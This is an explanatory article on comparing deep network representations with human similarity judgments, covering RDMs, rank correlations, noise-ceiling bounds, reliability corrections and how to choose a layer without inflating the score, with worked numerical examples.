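# Comparing deep network representations with human similarity judgments, and what noise ceilings show

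## Similarity judgments, network layers and how the two are compared

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same items as similar and the same items as different. The systems are usually a group of people and a deep neural network, and the items are usually images, such as photographs of objects or faces. A network is closely aligned with people if the images that are far apart in its internal representation are also the ones people find dissimilar. This is separate from whether the network shares human goals or values, which is also called "alignment".

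A network's representation of an image is the pattern of activity that the image produces in one of the network's layers, which researchers can measure exactly. Psychologists cannot measure mental representations this way, so they infer them from behaviour, often from dissimilarity judgments, in which people report how different two items look.

### Similarity as distance, and Tversky's objection

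Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, explain that this inference is possible because any rule that assigns a similarity to every pair of items implies some representation of those items. Brain recordings do not replace the judgments. In the studies reviewed in *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013), activity in the higher visual areas of the brain matches human judgments closely, but the judgments separate humans from other animals, and natural from man-made objects, much more sharply than the brain activity does.

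The psychologist Roger Shepard did much to develop the idea that similarity behaves like distance. In *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, Shepard (1987) treated stimuli as points in a "psychological space", with distances set so that one decreasing function of distance would give the probability that a response learned to one stimulus carries over to another. That function was close to an exponential decay, roughly e^(−kd) for a distance d and some constant k. Shepard and Kannappan (1990) summarise the derivation in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. A learner, such as an animal that has fallen ill after eating a berry, assumes that the first stimulus belongs to some region of the space whose members all have the same consequence, but does not know the region's location or size. Averaged over all the regions that could contain the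 first berry, the probability that a second berry also lies inside decreases about exponentially with its distance from the first.

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human similarity judgments break the rules that distances must obey. An item's distance to itself must be zero, the distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a, and the distance from a to c can't exceed the distance through b. Tversky challenged the last rule, the triangle inequality, with an example adapted from William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba to Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

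His evidence against symmetry came from experiments. Two groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, one group judging how similar country a is to country b and the other how similar b is to a. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. For example, students rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Experiments with drawn figures gave the same result, as did a task without ratings, in which people saw two block letters flash up and said whether they were the same. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the letter under test was contained in the standard, as F is in E, and 12.4% of the time in the reverse case.

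Tversky's own account, the contrast model, replaces points with sets of features:

S(a,b) = θ·f(A∩B) − α·f(A−B) − β·f(B−A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of the two items, f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it. Someone who judges how similar a is to b concentrates on a, which makes α larger than β, so the judgments are asymmetric whenever one item is more salient than the other. The model predicts symmetry if the two items are equally salient, or if the question has no direction ("how similar are these two to each other?"). Tversky had picked pairs of countries in which one was much more prominent than the other. Asymmetry is much less of a problem for face photographs in a uniform style with an undirected question, and Tversky himself called symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts.

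He also objected that similarity depends on which other items are present. Students picked which of three schematic faces looked most like a neutral one. Two of the choices, one smiling and one frowning, were the same in both versions of the test. When the third face was smiling, 44% picked the fixed frowning face and 42% picked the fixed smiling face. When the third face was frowning, these figures changed to 12% and 80%.

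This result has not held up well in its original form. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, offer a simpler explanation, that a second frowning face splits the votes of everyone who thinks neutral looks like frowning. In four preregistered replications, they found a smaller shift in choices (a pooled effect of 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.43). When they had participants rank all the options, which removes vote-splitting, the effect fell to 0.09, with an interval that includes zero. One of the four samples still showed a clear shift. The broader claim about context has other support. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found reliable cycles in similarity judgments, which no fixed set of distances can produce. People judged a target more similar to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than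 to A.

Most work that compares networks with people uses distances anyway. This is a defensible approximation, but a network can then fail to match some of the human data because the comparison uses distances, regardless of what the network has learned.

### Three ways of collecting judgments

The most direct method is pairwise rating, in which a participant sees two images and rates their similarity with a number. Its drawback is the number of ratings required, since n images make n(n−1)/2 pairs. Peterson and colleagues used six sets of 120 images, such as animals, fruits and furniture. Each set has 7,140 pairs, and they collected ten ratings of every pair on a scale from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). This required 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 online workers, who rated four pairs at a time. The result is a table of average ratings, not a full set of judgments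 from any one person. Participants also use numerical scales differently, and one person's use can drift during a session. A variant reduces this drift by having participants drag several pairs at once along a single line from similar to dissimilar, which lets them compare each pair with the others.

In arrangement tasks, participants drag images around a screen until the distances between them match the perceived dissimilarities. One layout of 20 images yields 190 dissimilarities, which makes the method fast enough to get a complete table from each participant. But the screen has only two dimensions, and four points on a plane can't all be equally far from one another, so a person who finds four faces equally different can't arrange them accurately. To address this, researchers ask for several arrangements of different subsets, rescale them to agree on the pairs they share, and then average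 them. Distances on a screen are also always symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, even if the dissimilarities a participant perceives do not.

In an odd-one-out task, a type of forced choice, a participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Participants don't give numbers or distances, so their answers don't depend on how they use a scale, and the task needs little explanation. But each trial provides at most 1.6 bits of information, because there are only three possible answers, and it shows which pair is most similar without showing by how much. The number of possible triplets also grows quickly with the number of images, reaching 280,840 for 120 images. Researchers therefore collect a sample and either count how often people keep each pair together or fit a probability model to estimate the rest. The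 third image provides a context for comparing the other two, so the estimate for a pair averages over many contexts.

In some studies people judge similarity and in others dissimilarity, and analysts usually convert one into the other by flipping the scale. This is mostly harmless, as Tversky reports a correlation of −0.98 between the two kinds of rating, both for letters and for countries. The exceptions are pairs that people know a lot about. In one group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, but in another group, 70% chose the two Germanys as the more different pair.

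### From an image to a vector of activations

A deep neural network for images is a sequence of layers, each made up of many simple units. The first layer takes in the pixel values. Each unit in a later layer computes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before, typically applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the result, called its activation. Training sets the weights, for instance by adjusting them until the last layer gives the right object label for millions of photographs.

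A layer's representation of an image is a vector listing the activation of every unit in that layer. In AlexNet and VGG, two of the image classifiers that Peterson and colleagues tested, the last layer before the output has 4,096 units, so a set of 120 images produces a table with 4,096 columns and one row per image. Each layer produces its own table, so researchers also have to choose which layer to compare with human judgments, and a careless choice can inflate the score.

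The next step is to measure how far apart two such vectors are. For vectors x and y, three measures are common:

- squared Euclidean distance, Σ(xₖ − yₖ)², which adds up the squared differences unit by unit;
- cosine distance, 1 − Σxₖyₖ / (‖x‖·‖y‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of x, which depends only on the angle between the vectors;
- correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is Pearson's correlation across units. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting from each vector its own mean.

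Similarity measures can disagree about which images are close. Suppose a layer has only three units, and image A produces the activations (1, 2, 3), image B (2, 4, 6) and image C (2, 3, 4).

| Pair | Squared Euclidean | Cosine | 1 − Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.007 | 0 |

C is much closer to A than B is by squared Euclidean distance, but B is closer by cosine distance, because doubling every activation leaves the angle unchanged. Correlation distance ignores both the doubling and the added constant, so it treats all three images as identical. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the overall strength of a response means anything. Correlation distance can also place two images that barely activate a layer far apart, because tiny fluctuations count as much as large ones once the vectors are rescaled. The choice of distance may matter little in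 practice. Peterson and colleagues measured similarity by multiplying activations unit by unit and summing the products, and they got essentially identical results with Euclidean distance.

### Comparing two tables of dissimilarities

The distances between all pairs of images form a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. It has one row and one column per image, and each cell holds the dissimilarity between the row's image and the column's image. The diagonal is zero and the two halves mirror each other, so n images give n(n−1)/2 distinct values. For example, the six images in Kriegeskorte and Kievit's illustration give 15. Human judgments form a matrix of the same shape.

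Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, introduced the comparison of RDMs to neuroscience and gave the method its name. Comparing a network with a brain directly requires matching units to neurons or to points in a scan, and usually nobody knows the right matching. The problem is worse with human judgments, because nobody has a list of the mental dimensions that a network's thousands of units would have to match. RDMs avoid this correspondence problem because their rows and columns stand for images rather than units. The cell for face 3 and face 7 means the same thing in both RDMs, and reordering a layer's units leaves its RDM unchanged.

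The comparison builds on an older idea that Shepard called second-order isomorphism, in which only the relations among the representations have to mirror the relations among the objects. *Renewing the respect for similarity* contrasts this with first-order isomorphism, in which each representation has to resemble its own object.

Rank correlation measures how well two RDMs agree on the order of their dissimilarities. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as taking a square root, leaves the score unchanged. Pearson's correlation between the RDMs' cells instead rewards a straight-line relationship, and there is little reason to expect one between a 0-to-10 rating and a squared difference in activations. If Shepard was right about exponential decay, even a perfect model's distances would relate to judged similarity along a curve. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili,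 Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), a paper about brain data, therefore recommends assuming only that a model predicts the order of the dissimilarities.

Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. When no two values tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of pairs of images and d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Take four faces, which make six pairs. A person ranks the pairs from most alike (1) to most different (6), and a researcher ranks the same pairs by their distances in a network layer.

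| Face pair | Person's rank | Model's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. The model's ranking differs from the person's only in that two pairs of neighbouring ranks are swapped.

A model that only sorts images into categories predicts the same dissimilarity for many pairs of images, and Nili and colleagues show that with such ties, Spearman's ρ can be higher for the simplified model than for the true one. For these cases they recommend Kendall's τ_A, which is the share of cell pairs that the two RDMs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example, 13 of the 15 cell pairs agree and 2 do not, so τ_A is 0.733. This is a good deal lower than the earlier score for the same data, so scores from studies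 that use different coefficients are not comparable. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, have since proposed ρₐ, a variant of Spearman's coefficient that handles ties properly and is faster to compute than τ_A.

The cells of an RDM are also not independent, because each image contributes to n−1 of them. One odd photograph can shift a whole row, and a standard significance test for correlations would greatly overstate the significance of the result. Researchers instead shuffle the image labels of one table many times and check how often chance gives a correlation as high as the real one. This test can show that a model does better than chance, which is a low standard. Whether 0.886 is a good score depends on how closely a second person's ranking would match the first person's, which a noise ceiling estimates.

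## How a noise ceiling is defined and estimated

A noise ceiling estimates how well the true model would score, given how much the participants vary. The true model is a hypothetical model whose dissimilarities are exactly the ones that participants have in common, without individual quirks or careless answers. It would still score below 1, because it makes one prediction for everyone and participants disagree.

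Nili and colleagues use the ceiling to separate two explanations for a low score. If the best available model falls short of the ceiling, researchers should look for a better model. If that model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, they should improve the experiment, because more precise data might reveal faults in the model that the noise now hides.

In their procedure, the researcher correlates the model's RDM with each participant's RDM separately, then averages the correlations to get the model's score. The ceiling has to refer to the same quantity, because a score against individuals and a score against the group's average RDM have different ceilings. At least one well-known paper mistakenly mixed the two.

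### The best single prediction for a group

The first step is to find the RDM that agrees best, on average, with everyone in the group. Suppose there are n participants. Convert each participant's dissimilarities to ranks, subtract the mean rank, and rescale the list so that its squares sum to 1. Call the result zᵢ for participant i. Treat the model's dissimilarities in the same way and call the result m. Spearman's correlation ρᵢ between the model and participant i is then the sum of the products of the two lists, and it has a simple relation to the distance between them:

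‖zᵢ − m‖² = 2 − 2ρᵢ

A higher correlation means a shorter distance, so the model with the highest average correlation has the smallest average squared distance to the participants. The point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so averaging the participants' ranks gives the best prediction. Nili and colleagues describe this average as the centre of the cloud of individual RDMs.

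The same argument gives the best possible score, which is the length of the averaged list. Its square is the average of all n² correlations within the group, counting each participant's correlation of 1 with themselves. If r̄ is the average correlation between two different participants, this works out as

best score = √( r̄ + (1 − r̄)/n )

The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation. For Spearman's, it can give a slightly high value, because averaged ranks are usually fractions and converting them back to whole ranks loses some information.

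Other coefficients need a different preparation before averaging. For Pearson's correlation, the researcher standardizes each participant's dissimilarities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that someone who spreads images across the whole screen doesn't count for more than someone who uses only a corner. No similar preparation works for Kendall's τ_A. Nili and colleagues start from the average ranks and search step by step for something better, while the software from Schütt and colleagues uses the average ranks as an approximation. The ρₐ coefficient from Schütt and colleagues has the advantage of an exact formula for its ceiling.

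### The two bounds in a worked example

Nobody knows the true RDM, so Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on the score it would get. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's RDM with the average RDM of all participants and take the mean of these correlations. This is the best score any RDM could achieve on these data, but it overestimates the true RDM's score because each participant's own noise is part of the average. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's RDM with the average RDM of the *other* participants. This removes the bias, but the result tends to be too low because an average over a limited number of people is a noisy estimate of the true RDM.

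In the earlier example with four faces, one person and a model agreed at ρ = 0.886. Adding two more people makes it possible to calculate a ceiling.

| Face pair | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average rank | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.00 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.67 | 5 |

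Person A agrees with both B and C at 0.886, but B and C agree only at 0.657. The mean agreement across the three pairs is 0.810.

For the upper bound, the average ranks put the six pairs in the same order as person A does. The average ranking therefore has a correlation of 1 with A's ranking and 0.886 with both B's and C's, which gives a mean of 0.924. No other ranking of the six pairs has a higher mean correlation with these three people's rankings.

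For the lower bound, A's correlation with the average of B and C is 1, because both order the pairs the same way. B's correlation with the average of A and C, which has two ties, is 0.794. C's correlation with the average of A and B is also 0.794. The mean of the three correlations is 0.863.

The model agrees with A and B at 0.886 and with C at 0.600, so its score is 0.790. That is 92% of the lower bound and 86% of the upper bound. A percentage of the ceiling is hard to interpret unless the author says which bound it refers to.

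The model's 0.790 is also close to 0.810, so the model predicts a person's ranking about as well as one other person's ranking does. This is easier than reaching the ceiling, because even the average of two people's rankings predicts a third person's ranking better than either does alone. Averaging cancels out some of their individual quirks.

Real experiments use the same arithmetic with more people and more images. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), each participant arranged six pairs of faces per trial along a vertical line, from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair. Twelve people judged each set of twelve trials. The researchers computed Spearman's correlation on every trial and averaged over trials and participants. Their plots show the two bounds as a grey band and include the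 average of the other participants as if it were another model. For a fair comparison with that average, the choice of network layer should also exclude the held-out participant's judgments. Studies with forced choices usually measure accuracy instead, and their ceiling depends on how often people give the same answer.

### Why the truth should lie between the bounds

Schütt and colleagues offer another interpretation of the bounds, as two scores of one very flexible model. This model has a free parameter for every cell of the RDM, so it can produce any RDM, including the true one. The upper bound is its score when a researcher fits it to all participants and tests it on the same participants. This score is too high because the model overfits to the participants' noise. The lower bound is its cross-validated score, when the researcher fits it to all participants but one and tests it on the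 one left out. The fitted noise lowers this score because it doesn't recur in the new person. The true model contains no fitted noise, so it should score at least as high on average.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the bounds close in. Assume that each person's RDM consists of a shared truth plus independent noise, with the same amount of noise for everyone. Scale the total variance to 1. The shared part then has variance r̄, and the true model's correlation with one person is √r̄. The average of the other n − 1 people contains the whole of the shared part but only 1/(n − 1) of the noise variance, so the lower bound is about

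r̄ / √( r̄ + (1 − r̄)/(n − 1) )

If two people agree at 0.30 on average, the values are:

| Participants | Lower bound | True model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.548 | 0.730 |
| 12 | 0.497 | 0.548 | 0.599 |
| 60 | 0.537 | 0.548 | 0.558 |

Adding participants narrows the gap between the bounds but doesn't raise the true model's score, because the model is still compared with individual people, whose judgments are as noisy as before. Raising the score requires better data from each person, for example by averaging several judgments of the same pair. In the example with faces, √0.810 is 0.900, which lies between the bounds of 0.863 and 0.924.

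The bounds are estimated from a sample, so even a perfect model can fall slightly below the lower bound by chance. Schütt and colleagues therefore test whether a model lies *significantly* below it. If it doesn't, the data can't rule the model out, but this doesn't show that the model is right.

### Split-half reliability and correction for attenuation

Many researchers score models against the average of all participants' judgments instead of against each individual's. The ceiling then depends on the reliability of that average, meaning how well it would agree with the average from a new group of the same size. Running the experiment twice is expensive, so researchers usually estimate this reliability by randomly dividing the participants into two halves and correlating the halves' average judgments. They repeat this for many random divisions so that the estimate doesn't depend on any single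 one.

The resulting correlation, r, is too low for the purpose, because each half has only half as many people and so twice the noise variance of the full average. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. Let s be the variance of the shared part and e the noise variance in the full average. The halves correlate at r = s/(s + 2e), and two full groups would correlate at R = s/(s + e). Solving the first equation for e and inserting it into the second gives

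R = 2r / (1 + r)

A half-to-half correlation of 0.6 therefore becomes a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

It is tempting to conclude that no model can correlate with the average above 0.75, but the correct limit is higher. Reliability compares two noisy averages, while a model's prediction contains no measurement noise. Noise lowers the correlation only once when a perfect model meets the data, and twice when one set of data meets another. The perfect model's correlation is

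s / (√s · √(s + e)) = √R

which is √0.75 = 0.866 in this case. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) states the general rule: the highest possible correlation is the square root of signal variance divided by total variance.

Van Bree and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, warn against treating split-half reliability as the largest correlation a model can achieve. It looks like a correlation, but it gives the largest share of variance that a model can explain. The mistake makes the ceiling too low, so models appear closer to it than they are. Their review of the literature suggests that this mistaken interpretation is the most common one.

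Suppose a model correlates with the average judgments at 0.6. It seems to reach 80% of the ceiling if the ceiling is set at the reliability, 0.75, but it reaches only 69% if the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, 0.866. Squaring widens the gap. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations*, which compares models with perceived distances between objects, uses the corrected split-half correlation as the upper limit for any model and reports the squared ratio of the two correlations as the percentage of variance explained. That formula gives this model (0.6/0.75)² = 64% of the explainable variance, when the correct figure is 0.6²/0.75 = 48%. It would give a perfect model 133%, which is impossible. The error is small when the data are very reliable, because 0.95 and its square root, 0.975, are nearly the same.

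The bounds of Nili and colleagues need no square root because they are already correlations between a noisy individual and something close to the truth. But the mean agreement between two people is a reliability, and using it as a ceiling sets the ceiling too low. In the example with faces, the mean agreement was 0.810, while the best possible ranking scored 0.924.

Researchers can also estimate how well a model would match the judgments if the judgments contained no noise. This is called correction for attenuation, because noise attenuates, or weakens, correlations. For a noiseless model, they divide the observed correlation by √R. If both measurements are noisy, as when comparing judgments from two tasks, they divide by √(R₁R₂), the geometric mean of the two reliabilities.

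*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) reports both kinds of ceiling. It compares image models with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from 61 people who had looked at 55 street scenes in Berlin. These are brain recordings, not judgments, but the ceilings are calculated the same way. The split-half reliability of the average RDM was 0.578, or 0.732 after the Spearman-Brown correction. The best model, a layer of the image network DINOv2, correlated with the average RDM at 0.390, which becomes 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456 after correction for attenuation. Against individual participants, the same layer scored 0.098, which is 51% of the lower-bound ceiling of 0.193.

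The raw scores, 0.390 and 0.098, look like results from two different models, but the corrected scores nearly agree. Tan and Deng expected the second percentage to be somewhat higher because it comes from dividing by a lower bound. They also square the corrected correlation, 0.456, to get the share of variance explained, 0.21. The best model therefore reaches about half of the ceiling when measured by correlation, which is equivalent to about a fifth of the explainable variance.

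Correction for attenuation becomes unstable when reliability is low. Tan and Deng also asked whether the brain's RDM changes with the question that viewers are about to answer, such as how safe or beautiful a street looks. They correlated the RDMs from different questions and divided by the reliabilities. A result of 1 would mean that the RDMs differ only because of noise. They obtained 1.06 overall and 1.22 in a time window where the reliability was 0.084. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but dividing by a small, uncertain reliability can produce an estimate that does. In their simulations, the method detected large effects of the question, so the result is still evidence against effects that large. The method could have missed an effect about as small as its bias.

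### How ceilings have gone wrong

The upper bound is above zero even when participants have nothing in common. If r̄ is 0, the formula √(r̄ + (1 − r̄)/n) reduces to 1/√n, because each participant still correlates with their own contribution to the average. Tan and Deng confirmed this with recordings made just before each scene appeared, when brain activity can't depend on the scene. For 61 people the formula predicts an upper bound of 0.128, which matched the measured value, while the measured lower bound was 0.000. They therefore report all their percentages relative to the lower bound. With 12 participants per image set, a common number in studies of judgments, the upper bound for random answers would be close to 0.29. A model that scored 0.25 would then seem to fall just short of the ceiling, even though the participants' answers would share nothing for it to explain.

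The lower bound has a different weakness, because it counts everything that participants share, including artefacts of the experiment. In the Berlin study, the scenes were split into the same two recording blocks for every participant. Any difference between the blocks made scenes from different blocks look dissimilar in everyone's data. Before Tan and Deng removed this difference, the lower bound was 0.281, and an RDM that encoded only each scene's block reached 78% of it. Afterwards, the lower bound was 0.193 and that RDM scored −0.01. Similarity judgments could have the same problem if all participants saw the images in one fixed order or always arranged the same subsets together. Randomising the order separately for each person avoids it.

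A third kind of error is comparing a score with the wrong ceiling. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. No single layer of their deep network reached the noise ceiling for the human data. They then trained classifiers on the network's features to separate categories such as faces and non-faces, and combined the classifiers' outputs with the layers, using weights fitted to the brain data. This combined model reached the ceiling on images not used in the fitting, and they concluded that it "fully explained" the data.

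Six years later, Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020) reported in *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity* that the original paper should not have included the human ceilings. To make the human data comparable with data from monkeys, the original analysis had averaged them across participants before scoring the models, but the ceilings reflected the variability of individuals.

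In the example with faces, the model scores 0.790 against individuals, which is below both bounds for individuals (0.863 and 0.924). It scores higher against the average ranking, 0.886, because averaging has removed some of the noise. Comparing that higher score with the bounds for individuals would make the model seem as good as the data allow.

With an appropriate ceiling, the combined model from 2014 no longer reached the lower bound, but the shortfall was not significant. Storrs and colleagues say that the claim that the model fully explains the data was overstated, but that the correction doesn't affect the paper's other claims. They also note that finding the right ceiling for a fitted model isn't trivial. When a model is fitted on some images and tested on others, only part of the RDM counts towards its score, so the ceiling has to be calculated from that same part. The software from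 Schütt and colleagues now calculates the ceiling only on the held-out test images.

### Which results from brain recordings apply to judgments

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent analysis of ceilings, examines five ways to estimate a ceiling for brain scores. In many brain studies, researchers compute these scores by fitting a linear mapping from a network's activations to each recorded response, such as the signal at one point in a brain scan, and scoring the mapping's predictions on new data. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues derived formulas for four of the estimation methods and tested those four on three sets of brain recordings and on simulated data resembling each set. They tested the fifth on only one set and its simulated counterpart, because the other two sets contained too few images. They found that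 the common methods underestimate the true ceiling in various settings. They did not study RDM comparison, so their results apply only partly to similarity judgments.

The standard methods work well when repeated recordings share the same underlying response, as when one person sees the same images many times under constant conditions. Split-half reliability with the Spearman-Brown correction then recovers the ceiling for averaged data if all recordings are equally noisy. As the number of recordings grows, the correlation between each recording and the average of the others approaches the ceiling for single recordings from below. If the average includes the recording itself, the correlation usually approaches that ceiling from above. The lower and upper bounds use these same two calculations on dissimilarities instead of single responses, so the result also applies to them.

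If the underlying responses differ, as they do between people, the same two methods level off below the true ceiling, no matter how many people take part. In simulations with such differences, the supposed upper bound fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight recordings. This happens because the researcher fits the mapping separately for each person, so it can reproduce patterns specific to that person, which an average over people can't.

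Maier and colleagues point out that this bias doesn't affect methods that make one prediction for everyone, such as RDM comparison. A network whose features aren't reweighted has the same RDM for all participants, and no single RDM can exceed the upper bound, however much participants differ. The ordinary bounds would be too low if a researcher reweighted the features separately for each participant, because the model could then fit individual differences, such as one person giving more weight to hair and another to face shape.

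Split-half reliability also underestimates the ceiling when people differ, though the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of people grows. For similarity judgments, whether this is an error depends on the question. The average judgment of twenty people partly reflects their individual preferences, which a model could in principle predict too. The split-half method treats these preferences as noise because the two halves consist of different people. This is appropriate for a study of how people in general see faces. Maier and colleagues accept that restricting the question to what most brains share would lower the true ceiling, although they expect some underestimation to remain.

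Their finding that noise correlated between recordings inflates every estimate also largely applies to similarity judgments, and the blocks in the Berlin study had this effect. They also found that split-half estimates can be too high when the true ceiling is low and there are few data points, because the calculation replaces negative values with zero but keeps values that are too high by chance. An experiment with few images and little agreement between participants would face the same risk.

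The fifth method fits a linear model to predict one person's recording from everyone else's, then extrapolates to an infinite number of people. It has no counterpart in comparisons without fitting. Maier and colleagues found that it, too, tends to underestimate the ceiling, and suggest that this may explain why published models of the brain often score above their ceilings.

When only a lower bound is available, they advise reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. For the model in the faces example, the range would be 0.79 to 0.92. This range is wide, but reporting it avoids treating the lower bound as the ceiling.

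### What a ceiling leaves out

Guo and colleagues describe the behavioural ceiling as the best possible performance given the variability within and between participants. The bounds combine these two kinds of variability, which mean different things. If the three people in the example gave exactly the same rankings a week later, none of their disagreement would be random, but the bounds would still be 0.863 and 0.924. A single model can't score above 0.924, even though three models, one per person, could each score 1.

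Stable differences between people therefore count as noise, even if they reflect real differences in perception. A model at the ceiling captures what the group shares and may reveal little about how any one member sees the images. Separating stable differences from inconsistency in each person's judgments requires repeated judgments from the same people, which only some studies collect.

A ceiling is also specific to one dataset and one way of analysing it. Tan and Deng found lower bounds between about 0.12 and 0.16 from roughly 150 milliseconds onwards when they analysed single moments. For the same participants, the lower bound was 0.193 when they averaged the dissimilarities over a 350-millisecond window, because averaging removed some noise. Similarly, a study that averages several ratings per pair will have a higher ceiling than one that collects a single rating, so a raw score of 0.4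 could be mediocre in the first study and excellent in the second.

Dividing by the ceiling corrects for part of this, but it can't restore information lost to noise. If a model's dissimilarities correlate with the shared truth at c, its expected score against individuals is c·√r̄, where r̄ is the mean correlation between participants. With 60 participants and r̄ = 0.64, the bounds are 0.796 and 0.804, and a mediocre model with c = 0.5 scores 0.40, well below the lower bound. With five participants and r̄ = 0.04, the bounds are 0.076 and 0.482, and the same model scores 0.10, which is above the lower bound.

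The weak model reaches the ceiling in the second experiment because the average of four people's noisy judgments is even less accurate than the model. Better models would score between 0.10 and 0.20, and with so few participants the differences between them would be hard to detect. A report that a network "reaches the noise ceiling" therefore means little without the height of the lower bound, the distance between the two bounds, and the number of participants used to estimate them.

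## Choosing the most predictive layer without inflating the score

A network has one RDM per layer, but researchers usually want a single score for the whole network. Guo and colleagues compared six networks that share an architecture, VGG-16, with 16 candidate layers each, giving 96 RDMs to compare with each set of human judgments. No theory predicts which layer will match the judgments best. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and late layers to more abstract ones, and a person comparing two faces may use both. The best layer also changed with the images. Middle layers did best on computer-generated faces seen from the front, while late layers did best on photorealistic faces in the two most successful networks.

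Researchers can avoid selecting a layer by its score if they fix the layer beforehand. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), which compares networks with brain scans, assigns a layer to each brain region on anatomical grounds. For example, it assigns the first layer to V1, the first visual area of the cortex. When the analysis allowed any layer, an untrained network's score for V1 rose from 0.053 to 0.102. The highest-scoring layer was a late one that reduces its input to 512 numbers, an unlikely counterpart to V1, and the paper gives this as a reason to keep the layers fixed. Similarity judgments provide no anatomical basis for assigning a layer. A researcher could always use the last layer before the output, but a network whose middle layers match people well would then get a low score.

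### Why the best of many layers looks better than it is

Many researchers therefore try every layer and report the best one. If they choose the layer and score it on the same data, the score is too high, because the best layer's lead is usually partly due to chance.

Suppose all 16 layers of a network have a true correlation of 0.40 with people's judgments, and sampling error shifts each measured correlation independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 16 such measurements is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will score about 0.40 + 1.77 × 0.05 = 0.49. If the noise ceiling is 0.50, the network seems to reach 98% of it, when the correct figure is 80%.

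Inflation is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring layers have similar RDMs, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the layers shared 80% of their error variance, the expected maximum would be about 0.44. Luck also matters less when one layer is truly much better than the rest.

The bias grows with the number of layers. In the example with independent errors, the expected maximum is 0.47 for 8 layers and 0.50 for 32, so a deeper network can score higher than a shallower one without being any better. This problem arose in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), where the number of layers in the models correlated at 0.94 with the number of parameters. Reporting the best layer could by itself have made larger models look more brain-like. As a check, the researchers divided the participants into five groups, chose each model's layer using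 four groups and scored it on the fifth.

### Leave-one-participant-out selection

Guo and colleagues treat the layer as a nuisance parameter, meaning an unknown that the analysis has to deal with although the research question isn't about it. They use leave-one-participant-out cross-validation, separately for each network and each set of face pairs:

1. Leave out one of the twelve participants who judged the set.
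2. For each layer, calculate the squared Euclidean distance between the two faces in every pair. Within each trial, correlate the order of the six distances with the order given by each of the other eleven participants, then average over trials and participants.
3. Pick the layer with the highest average.
4. Correlate that layer's distances with the judgments of the participant left out, again trial by trial.
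5. Repeat this for every participant and average the results.

A smaller example, with four participants and three layers, shows the effect.

| Layer | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 14 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Layer 5 has the highest mean, so choosing and scoring on the same data gives 0.39. But layer 5 leads only because of participant A. When A is left out, layer 9 predicts the other three better (0.41 against 0.35), so layer 9 is chosen and scores only 0.30 on A. When B, C or D is left out, layer 5 is chosen and scores 0.40, 0.30 and 0.36 respectively. The mean of the four held-out scores is 0.34.

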